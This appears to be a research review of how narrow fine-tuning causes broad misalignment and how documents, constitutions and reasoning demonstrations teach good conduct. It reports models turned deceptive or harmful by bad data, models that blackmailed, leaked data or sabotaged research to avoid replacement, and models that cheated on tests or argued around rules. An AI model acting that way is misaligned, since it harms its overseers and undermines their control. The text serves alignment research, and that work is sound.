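Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the training topic. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero.

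The Ministral model's extreme result may partly reflect a loss of general ability, since its scores on ability tests also fell by nearly 7 percentage points. The Qwen model's extreme result may partly reflect its unusual design, which may have limited what the fine-tuning could change. Each combination also had only one training run. Still, susceptibility varied greatly and had no clear relationship to model size.

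The original insecure-code dataset had surprisingly little effect on these models. They averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions after training on it, though they became more discriminatory. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the security-course result either. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version. There is therefore much better evidence that training on bad advice changes behaviour broadly than that the implied intention determines whether this happens.

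### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A training set of bad medical advice fits at least two rules: giving bad advice about everything, and giving bad advice only about medicine. Medical examples can't distinguish between them, so if the model learns the broad rule, something in the learner must favour it.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model to follow the narrow rule by adding a KL penalty. Such a penalty can discourage a model from changing its answers outside the training topic, and so from learning the broad rule. They could then compare the narrow and broad solutions for efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training examples equally well with a smaller change to the model, and more stable if small disturbances worsen the fit less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026),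 in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach by these measures.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such a bias can be. Suppose "give bad advice" takes 10 bits to specify and the exception for everything outside medicine takes another 8. A learner that halves a rule's probability for each extra bit favours the broad rule by 2⁸ to 1, or 256 to 1, however many medical examples it has seen. Now suppose the broad rule produces a good answer one time in ten. Each good answer to a legal or financial question in the training data then favours the narrow rule by 10 to 1, so three of them are enough to reverse the odds.

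Zhang and colleagues looked for other ways to reach a narrow solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different learning rate schedules. A narrow solution would have fitted the advice as well as the other runs did while harming the model's other answers less. No schedule achieved this to any useful degree. When they tested on at least 200 questions, a run that fitted the advice better than another never beat it on broad conduct by more than about 4 points out of 100. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

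If learning favours rules without exceptions, comparisons about kindness in a few settings should teach a model to be kind in general. That addresses one concern behind the underdetermination view, that a model will be considerate only in the settings labellers covered. But the bias favours rules that are easy for the model to learn, whether or not they are good. "Say what people like to hear" has no exceptions either, so a preference for broad rules doesn't determine whether the model learns that rule or kindness.

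### Characters from the training text

Wang and colleagues explain the spread as a change in the model's character. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after the model was trained on bad advice. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

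The most effective feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

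Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any training on harmful data. The model read the same answer after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four unrelated subjects. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score less than 0.001.

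Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before this fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results come from one researcher and one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, which could by itself explain why the misaligned answers disappeared. And because the model had already been through instruction tuning, the characters it had learned may not all have come from pretraining.

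### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that models are simply generalising to similar prompts, and reject explanations that invoke evil characters. They took 822 questions people had asked chatbots and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training questions. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

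Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers became less evil with every increase in distance. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). The harmful behaviour therefore spreads unevenly, and researchers can partly predict how it will spread before training begins. Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible result by another method. They used the model's earlier representations of the questions to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers would be.

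The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which are less noisy than single questions, and comes from whichever layer of each model gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

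They next changed the format of some training sets while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model were learning only that the assistant is malicious, the format shouldn't matter so much.

Their third challenge concerns misalignment directions, which researchers find by comparing a model's average internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found that different harmful datasets produce nearly the same direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8 on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Li and colleagues point out that the earlier datasets all took the form of requests for advice, and they obtained very different results once they included code.

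| Model | Training sets compared | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

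The oddest result is in the fourth row. The "unpopular tastes" set contains statements of harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it produces nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Either the model treats odd tastes as a sign of bad character, or the direction partly represents something else the two sets share, such as a contrary way of answering questions in a chat.

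Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can make another model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that a model has one dimension of goodness and that bad data lowers it. This explains part of the evidence. Across the 104 fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the eight kinds of bad behaviour. A single measure designed for this purpose would probably account for more. But among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often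 deception. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it more factually wrong. There seems to be a large general component and several smaller ones, roughly as the few-dimensions view predicts, although the "elephant" objection applies here too.

The character and similarity explanations are more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In this comparison, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't install a general evil persona. But the −0.08 is an average of very different results, including −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. Also, an instruction applies to the whole conversation, whereas a character learned from medical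 questions could well appear most strongly in response to similar questions, just as people's characters vary with the situation.

Similarity to the training data also leaves much unexplained. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but in four fine-tuned models it moved the average evil score across a range of 50 to 75 points. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these swings. The distances are also computed from the model's own representations, so they do not explain why a model represents some questions as alike. Experiments by Wynn and colleagues showed that how well a learner generalises depends on these representations.

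Some of the damage may come from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, but so did the most upvoted answers, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers aren't evidence of a bad character, so the further training probably made the models forget some of what they had learned from earlier feedback. Forgetting can't be the main cause, because models trained on correct, model-written answers stayed well behaved in Wang's and Domingues's experiments.

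These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens one of several ways of behaving that the model could already produce, and that the change fades as questions become less like the training data. This fading matters for training on feedback. A few hundred comparisons could improve the model's behaviour on most everyday requests but do little for an unusual, high-stakes situation, because it is very different from anything the labellers saw.

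### Undoing the damage

Good examples appear to reverse the change even faster than bad ones cause it. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model's code less secure than training on good code did.

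Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to distrust numbers this small. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference largely explained the result. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

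Rao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o or Wang's datasets, so the figure of 120 may still hold. They also failed to find a reliable internal sign of the change. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the trained parameters just as misalignment appears, but in their runs such turns occurred without corresponding to the model's behaviour.

Even if 120 examples are enough for GPT-4o, they don't show how much data it takes to teach good conduct in the first place. OpenAI had already used far more feedback to train that model to be a well-behaved assistant, and the insecure code may have suppressed this training without erasing it. Restoring an existing character should take less information than building one or selecting it for the first time.

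### Broad good conduct from narrow good data

A better test of the reverse case starts with a model that has had no safety training. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B only to be helpful, and the resulting model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 good responses to harmful requests of a single kind, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model wrote the good responses by following one of four short constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans.

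All the narrowly trained models became much safer. Even the worst gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The models also improved on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of their training data. For example, the models trained on illegal acts became safer on misinformation.

Covering more kinds of harm also helped. Models trained on 500 examples spread across many categories were safer than models trained on 500 from one. Nadaf found that variety also strengthened the effect of bad data, with a fixed number of examples doing more broad damage when they came from four subjects instead of one. When feedback is limited, covering more areas seems to help more than adding examples in a single area.

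The models also learned something of the ethical theory behind their examples. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on responses based on consequences agreed more with utilitarian statements, and those trained on responses based on duties agreed more with statements about moral rules, even when all their safety examples concerned one kind of harm. Models trained on obedience matched their theory less closely. If narrow examples only activated a generic good assistant, the four groups should have answered alike. However, the responses may have mentioned duties or consequences, so the models could have learned only which vocabulary to favour. A model that agrees with a statement about ethics also may not act on it.

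This is evidence that good conduct can generalise, but less broadly than harmful conduct did in the original accident. Requests for help with harassment and requests for help with weapons are obviously similar, and a model that had learned to refuse anything suspicious would do well on both. Betley's model was trained on flawed code and then gave harmful answers about everyday life. The matching experiment would train an unsafe model only on careful programming and then test whether it became kinder to people in distress. The closest result so far may be Lin and colleagues' result with their renewable energy prompt, but that prompt also told the model to be harmless.

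## Whether teaching reasons reduces the examples needed

Examples of good conduct rarely show why the conduct is good. A refusal to help with harassment, for example, could come from concern for people, respect for the law or a habit of avoiding anything suspicious. Developers can add more examples or teach the reasons as well. In 2026, several research groups tested teaching the reasons. They used written demonstrations and documents rather than comparisons, so their results show how much text it takes to teach a value, but not how many comparisons it would take.

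### Documents before demonstrations

Some developers publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching a model the contents of such a document in an extra training stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model learns to predict varied synthetic texts that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, as it would any other text. The aim is for the model to generalise from the later demonstrations in the way these texts describe.

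Li and colleagues first tried this by writing two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

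This is direct evidence of underdetermination, because the same examples were consistent with two different values. More cheese examples wouldn't have helped, since both explanations predict every choice of cheese equally well. If the documents make one explanation 100 times as likely as the other, which takes only about 6.6 bits of information, the odds stay at 100 to 1 however many cheese examples follow.

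A developer could also separate the two values with the right examples, such as a choice between a cheap imported cheese and an expensive American one, but would first have to think of the rival explanation. Stating the reason takes little work because it can exclude rival explanations that nobody has thought of.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They calculated how much the documents and the cheese examples achieved together, beyond what each achieved alone. Of the twelve results (two values for each model), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The average effect was about 6 percentage points. Their Llama model showed an effect of 16 points for America and none for affordability.

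In three of the six models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them. So the documents probably taught much of the value directly, rather than changing what the model learned from the examples. Each result came from a single training run, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four, so individual figures may be unreliable. The replication weakens the case for using documents as a remedy more than the case that examples underdetermine values, since the cheese preferences are compatible with both values whichever one a model learns.

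### From cheese to self-preservation

In a more serious test, Li and colleagues had a model handle a company's email and discover that it was about to be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Their spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the ends justify the means" is a risky principle for anyone with limited knowledge, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, with no email or tools.

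The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action. The last row gives the rates Baines and colleagues measured in their own tests of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |
| Documents, then demonstrations (retested) | 3% | 11% |

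The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, demonstrations alone produced most of the improvement, and in the retest the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11%. Both models had been instruction-tuned before they were trained on the documents. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that they normally apply the method earlier but wanted to know whether it would help finished models.

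Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained no written-out reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures come from one training run per setting.

The reduction looks smaller when counted in tokens. A factor of 60 can only come from comparing roughly the smallest and largest sets, say 1,250 demonstrations with 75,000. In that case, the documents contain about 560 tokens for each of the 73,750 demonstrations they replaced. A thoughtful answer to a hard question can easily be that long, so the total amount of training text may hardly have changed. If the factor of 10 came from comparing 1,250 demonstrations with 12,500, the documents contain about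 3,600 tokens for each demonstration they replaced, and the total probably rose.

Qwen3's results with and without documents converged at the largest training set sizes. Even without documents, it almost stopped misbehaving when given enough demonstrations with written-out reasoning. On this test, the documents reduced the number of examples needed but didn't add anything that more examples couldn't. A harder test might still show a difference, since neither version had much room left to improve.

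### Refusing without explaining

Anthropic studied the same scenarios because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior to feedback training that consisted almost entirely of chat. In this account, the training hadn't taught the models how to behave when they could use tools and act by themselves, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

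Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct as the average over three kinds of scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation in generated scenarios very like the tests, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, this time with extra instructions for the model to think carefully about ethics, openness and human oversight. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed its values instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Training on these answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

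| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 refusals of similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a bare refusal looks the same whether the assistant thought blackmailing someone was wrong or never noticed the chance to do it. However, the extra instructions also asked for transparency and deference to people, so the answers may have differed in more than their reasons. A cleaner test would be to delete the reasons from the better answers and train on what remained.

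The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, users facing dilemmas ask for advice and the assistant replies thoughtfully. In one example, someone responsible for a power grid's security asks whether to let automatic defences act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of temptations, which is about 28 times as much data. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

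Training on advice alone wasn't enough, and the quality of the answers mattered most. In the last step of preparing the data, a model compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

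Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote this advice, and the researchers then trained the same model on it. A model that misbehaved in 22% of tests could therefore, when given the constitution, write the training material that cut its own rate to about 1%. This is some of the best evidence for the selection view. The model already had nearly all the moral understanding it needed, and the training made it act on that understanding where it previously hadn't.

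All of these figures come from the company that sells the model and cover three kinds of temptation. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind the models of late 2026, and a more capable model may more easily recognise that such a scenario is a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other dangerous behaviour, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

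### What replaces the human labels

Both projects reduced one kind of data by supplying others, so neither shows that human values can be taught with little information. Li and colleagues needed fewer demonstrations because they added 41 million tokens of documents. Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of advice because they had a long written constitution and a capable model to apply it. In both cases, people wrote a description of good conduct, and a language model turned it into training data.

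Such a description can carry far more information than a typical set of comparisons. Suppose a constitution is 20,000 tokens long and carries 2 bits per token, the figure assumed earlier for written answers. It then contains 40,000 bits, as much as 250,000 comparisons at 0.16 bit each, whereas InstructGPT used 33,000 comparisons. The constitution is also about the intended values, while a comparison between two replies may depend mostly on their length or layout.

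The model that does the rewriting also contributes information. It has learned from an enormous amount of text what honesty and manipulation are, and from earlier human feedback how an assistant should apply those ideas. The same method would produce nothing useful with an untrained network. It therefore still depends on the human judgements used to train earlier models, but developers can reuse those judgements instead of paying for new ones.

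Anthropic first replaced human labels in this way in *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. At the time, people usually judged which of two responses was less harmful, but Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for a model to apply instead. A model answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and revise its answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then used the principles to choose the less harmful of two responses, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

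In 2022, however, the principles were used only to produce better answers and verdicts, and the model in training had to learn whatever pattern these shared. The newer methods also put the principles and the arguments for them into the training text. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the training used hundreds of millions of tokens, about a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset, and the blackmail rate was still falling as they added more.

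### When examples contradict the reasons

Real training data contain mistakes, so demonstrations can conflict with the documents. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares work out fairly. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the model later had to choose between the fair crew and the cheapest one, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

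They then repeated the fine-tuning, but in 164 (2%) of the examples, the assistant chose a cheaper crew that the charter ruled out. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In the opposite experiment, a model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This fell to 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

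A perfect learner given the same documents and examples might have got the same results, so they don't necessarily show that the documents failed. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" fits 8,028. Even if the learner assumes that the charter is broken 2% of the time, it needs about 1,160 bits to record which examples break it. To outweigh that, the documents would have to make the charter rule 2¹¹⁶⁰ times as likely as the cheapest-crew rule. So a reason can decide between values that fit the examples equally well, but a small, consistent error in the examples can outweigh it.

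The documents gave more protection in the company email scenarios. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's good demonstrations with bad ones, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%. When 20% of the demonstrations were bad, the model with the documents was as harmful as the original model. The documents may have given more protection here because Qwen had already learned a lot about blackmail and loyalty in pretraining, but nothing about an invented shipping charter.

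The charter also made it possible to test whether descriptions can replace examples. It had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of what the documents taught came from the examples in them. But the clauses are mostly tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the crew that has waited longest, and nobody could work out their exact order from an understanding of fairness. The result is therefore stronger evidence against teaching by describing rules than against teaching moral reasons.

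### Results from other laboratories

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) tested both methods on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than the Qwen ones. Chat demonstrations, mainly advice on difficult questions, improved the model's results on all four of the paper's safety tests, which included agentic tasks and long conversations in which another model played a client with delusions. Documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the demonstrations.

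This supports Anthropic's finding that advice can improve conduct in very different situations, though the team didn't compare demonstrations with and without reasons. The documents were much harder to use. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and many attempts damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

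Two months before the Anthropic studies, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a more negative result. The researchers used the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs choose between good and bad conduct. They trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens in which the AI chose well and explained why it had avoided the alternative, and another copy on documents in which it chose badly.

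After further training in reasoning, the well-behaved documents still helped on questions close to their own content. On most chat tests, the two copies behaved about equally well. On agentic tests, neither differed reliably from a model trained without such documents. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the model had no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by demonstrations. Reasons appear to work best when they are added to examples rather than used in place of them.

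### The same rules with and without reasons

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reasons, because a model that reads a spec learns what to do as well as why. Li and colleagues came closer with three specs that shared five rules. One stated only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced harmful actions. The specs differed most clearly in how often the models reinterpreted a rule to excuse breaking it. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with only the five rules, 12% with the more detailed rules, and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2%, and 0%.

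Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no advantage from teaching reasons. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that gave the same five rules with no reason, with their assigned reason, or with a reason based on American interests. They then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. The three versions became about equally harmful and argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often.

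The reasons in this experiment were odd. The model was to avoid causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting American systems. That reason has nothing to do with the victims, so it gives little guidance about which acts are harmful. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Their result shows that attaching any reason at all to a rule isn't enough, but not whether a good moral reason would have held up better.

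There is also evidence that models can generalize good conduct without being taught the reasons for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded good conduct. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11 percentage points higher. For example, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks, although the added data included no coding examples that rewarded honesty.

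Studies of emergent misalignment had left it unclear whether narrow good data could produce such broad improvement. This result suggests that examples can sometimes teach a general value without explanations. But in the project's main dataset, every conversation came with detailed written criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. The model learned from scores that depended on these criteria, although it never had to read them.

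## How the training procedure changes the amount of feedback needed

Ten thousand comparisons can change a model a lot or a little, depending on which responses people compare and how the developer trains on their judgments. If a better procedure gets the same result from a tenth of the feedback, the rest wasn't needed to learn what people prefer. So the amount of feedback developers use depends on their methods as well as on the structure of human values.

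### What feedback can change

Preference fine-tuning maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, and the best attainable model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). To see why, take a single prompt and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for the score in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

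β · log Z − β · average of log(π(y)/π*(y)),

where the average is over responses drawn from π. The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

Suppose a model gives an acceptable response to an awkward request 5% of the time, and this response scores 3β higher than every other response. Its new weight is 0.05 × e³ ≈ 1.00, against 0.95 for the others combined, so its probability rises to about 51%. If its probability had started at one in a million, the same advantage would raise it only to about one in 50,000, and reaching 50% would take an advantage of nearly 14β.

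Feedback of this kind amplifies what the model already does some of the time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact limit for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best model can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, that factor is 148, so a one-in-a-million response can't become more common than about one in 6,700.

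This supports the selection view when pretraining has made considerate responses fairly common, but it is a problem when they are very rare. Developers can get around the limit by writing demonstrations of the rare response or by running the training again from the improved model. Real training also adjusts parameters that many responses share, so rewarding one considerate response can make similar ones more likely, an effect not included in the formula.

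### Why the penalty saves samples

The rearranged objective also implies that a model trained on inaccurate scores falls short of the best one by β times its KL divergence from π*. For example, if two responses start out equally likely, β = 1 and the true gap between their scores is 1, a reward model that overestimates the gap by 0.2 causes a shortfall of 0.0037. Overestimating it by 0.1 causes a shortfall of 0.00095. Halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter, and small errors have little effect because the objective is nearly flat around its maximum.

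With n samples, the typical error in an estimated score is proportional to 1/√n. Without the penalty, the standard guarantee is that the shortfall is proportional to this error, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. With the penalty, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error, so on the order of 1/ε samples are enough. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove this, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, along with a proof that no method can do better in general. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples at the 1/ε² rate, but only ten times as many at the 1/ε rate.

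The lower bound is proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the penalty helps only when ε is smaller than β, and a weak penalty helps very little. Part of the saving also comes from choosing an easier goal, which is to match the best model that stays near the starting one. If the starting model gives the right response one time in a million, the learner can fully meet that goal and still hardly ever give the right response.

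The proof also assumes coverage. Roughly, this means that if two possible reward functions nearly agree on the responses the starting model usually gives, they can't differ much on any response it could give. Zhao and colleagues measure this with D², the largest squared disagreement on any single response divided by the average squared disagreement over the model's usual responses. If "be considerate" and "be considerate unless nobody will find out" differ by one point on one prompt in 10,000 and agree everywhere else, D² is about 10,000. If they differ only on prompts outside the training set, there is no finite D², and the theorem gives no guarantee.

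The underdetermination view is about this second case. The theorem assumes that the training prompts can reveal a value, and shows how efficiently a developer can then learn it.

Where coverage holds, Zhao and colleagues need only two rounds of collection. People compare responses from the starting model, the developer trains an intermediate model on those comparisons, and people then compare responses from the intermediate model. The number of comparisons needed grows with D²/β² in the first round and with 1/(βε) in the second. Because D appears only in the first round, poor coverage adds a fixed number of comparisons, whereas in earlier analyses it multiplied the total.

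### When one response nearly always wins

The sample sizes in these theorems also contain a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the scores. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), the sample sizes in all existing guarantees for online methods, which collect new comparisons during training, grow exponentially with this range. The guarantees become useless when one response is clearly better than another, as often happens when a question has a right answer.

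This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. When one response wins almost every time, another win adds very little information about how much better it is. The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to measure the gap between two scores with a standard error of 1.

| True gap | How often the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

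A simple calculation suggests that the exponential growth is avoidable, although some theorists had conjectured that it was not. Suppose that four responses of intermediate quality divide the gap of 10 into five gaps of 2. Measuring each small gap takes about 48 comparisons, so about 240 comparisons measure the whole gap as accurately as 22,000 direct ones. The same paper presents SE-POPO, a method whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with the range of scores, and reports that it also beat existing methods in experiments.

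Moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees should behave like questions with right answers. For example, people will almost always choose honest advice over a cruel lie, so a learner can quickly learn from their choices which is better, but not how much weight to give honesty against other considerations. Such one-sided comparisons are very informative while the learner can't tell which response is better, but add almost nothing once it can.

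### Judging and writing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Gokul Swamy and colleagues argued in 2025 that reward models are useful partly for a similar reason. When a rule for judging responses is simpler than a rule for writing them, it can be learned from fewer comparisons. The language model can then write many responses and learn from the reward model's scores, which takes computing time but no further human judgement.

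The solution for π* makes this argument less obvious than it looks. Because Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

rA − rB = β · log(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π*(B)/π₀(B)).

Direct preference optimisation puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's scores. Both approaches use the same verdicts, and each set of score gaps corresponds to exactly one best model. Training a reward model therefore adds no information, so its advantage must come from simple judging rules being easier to find when data are limited.

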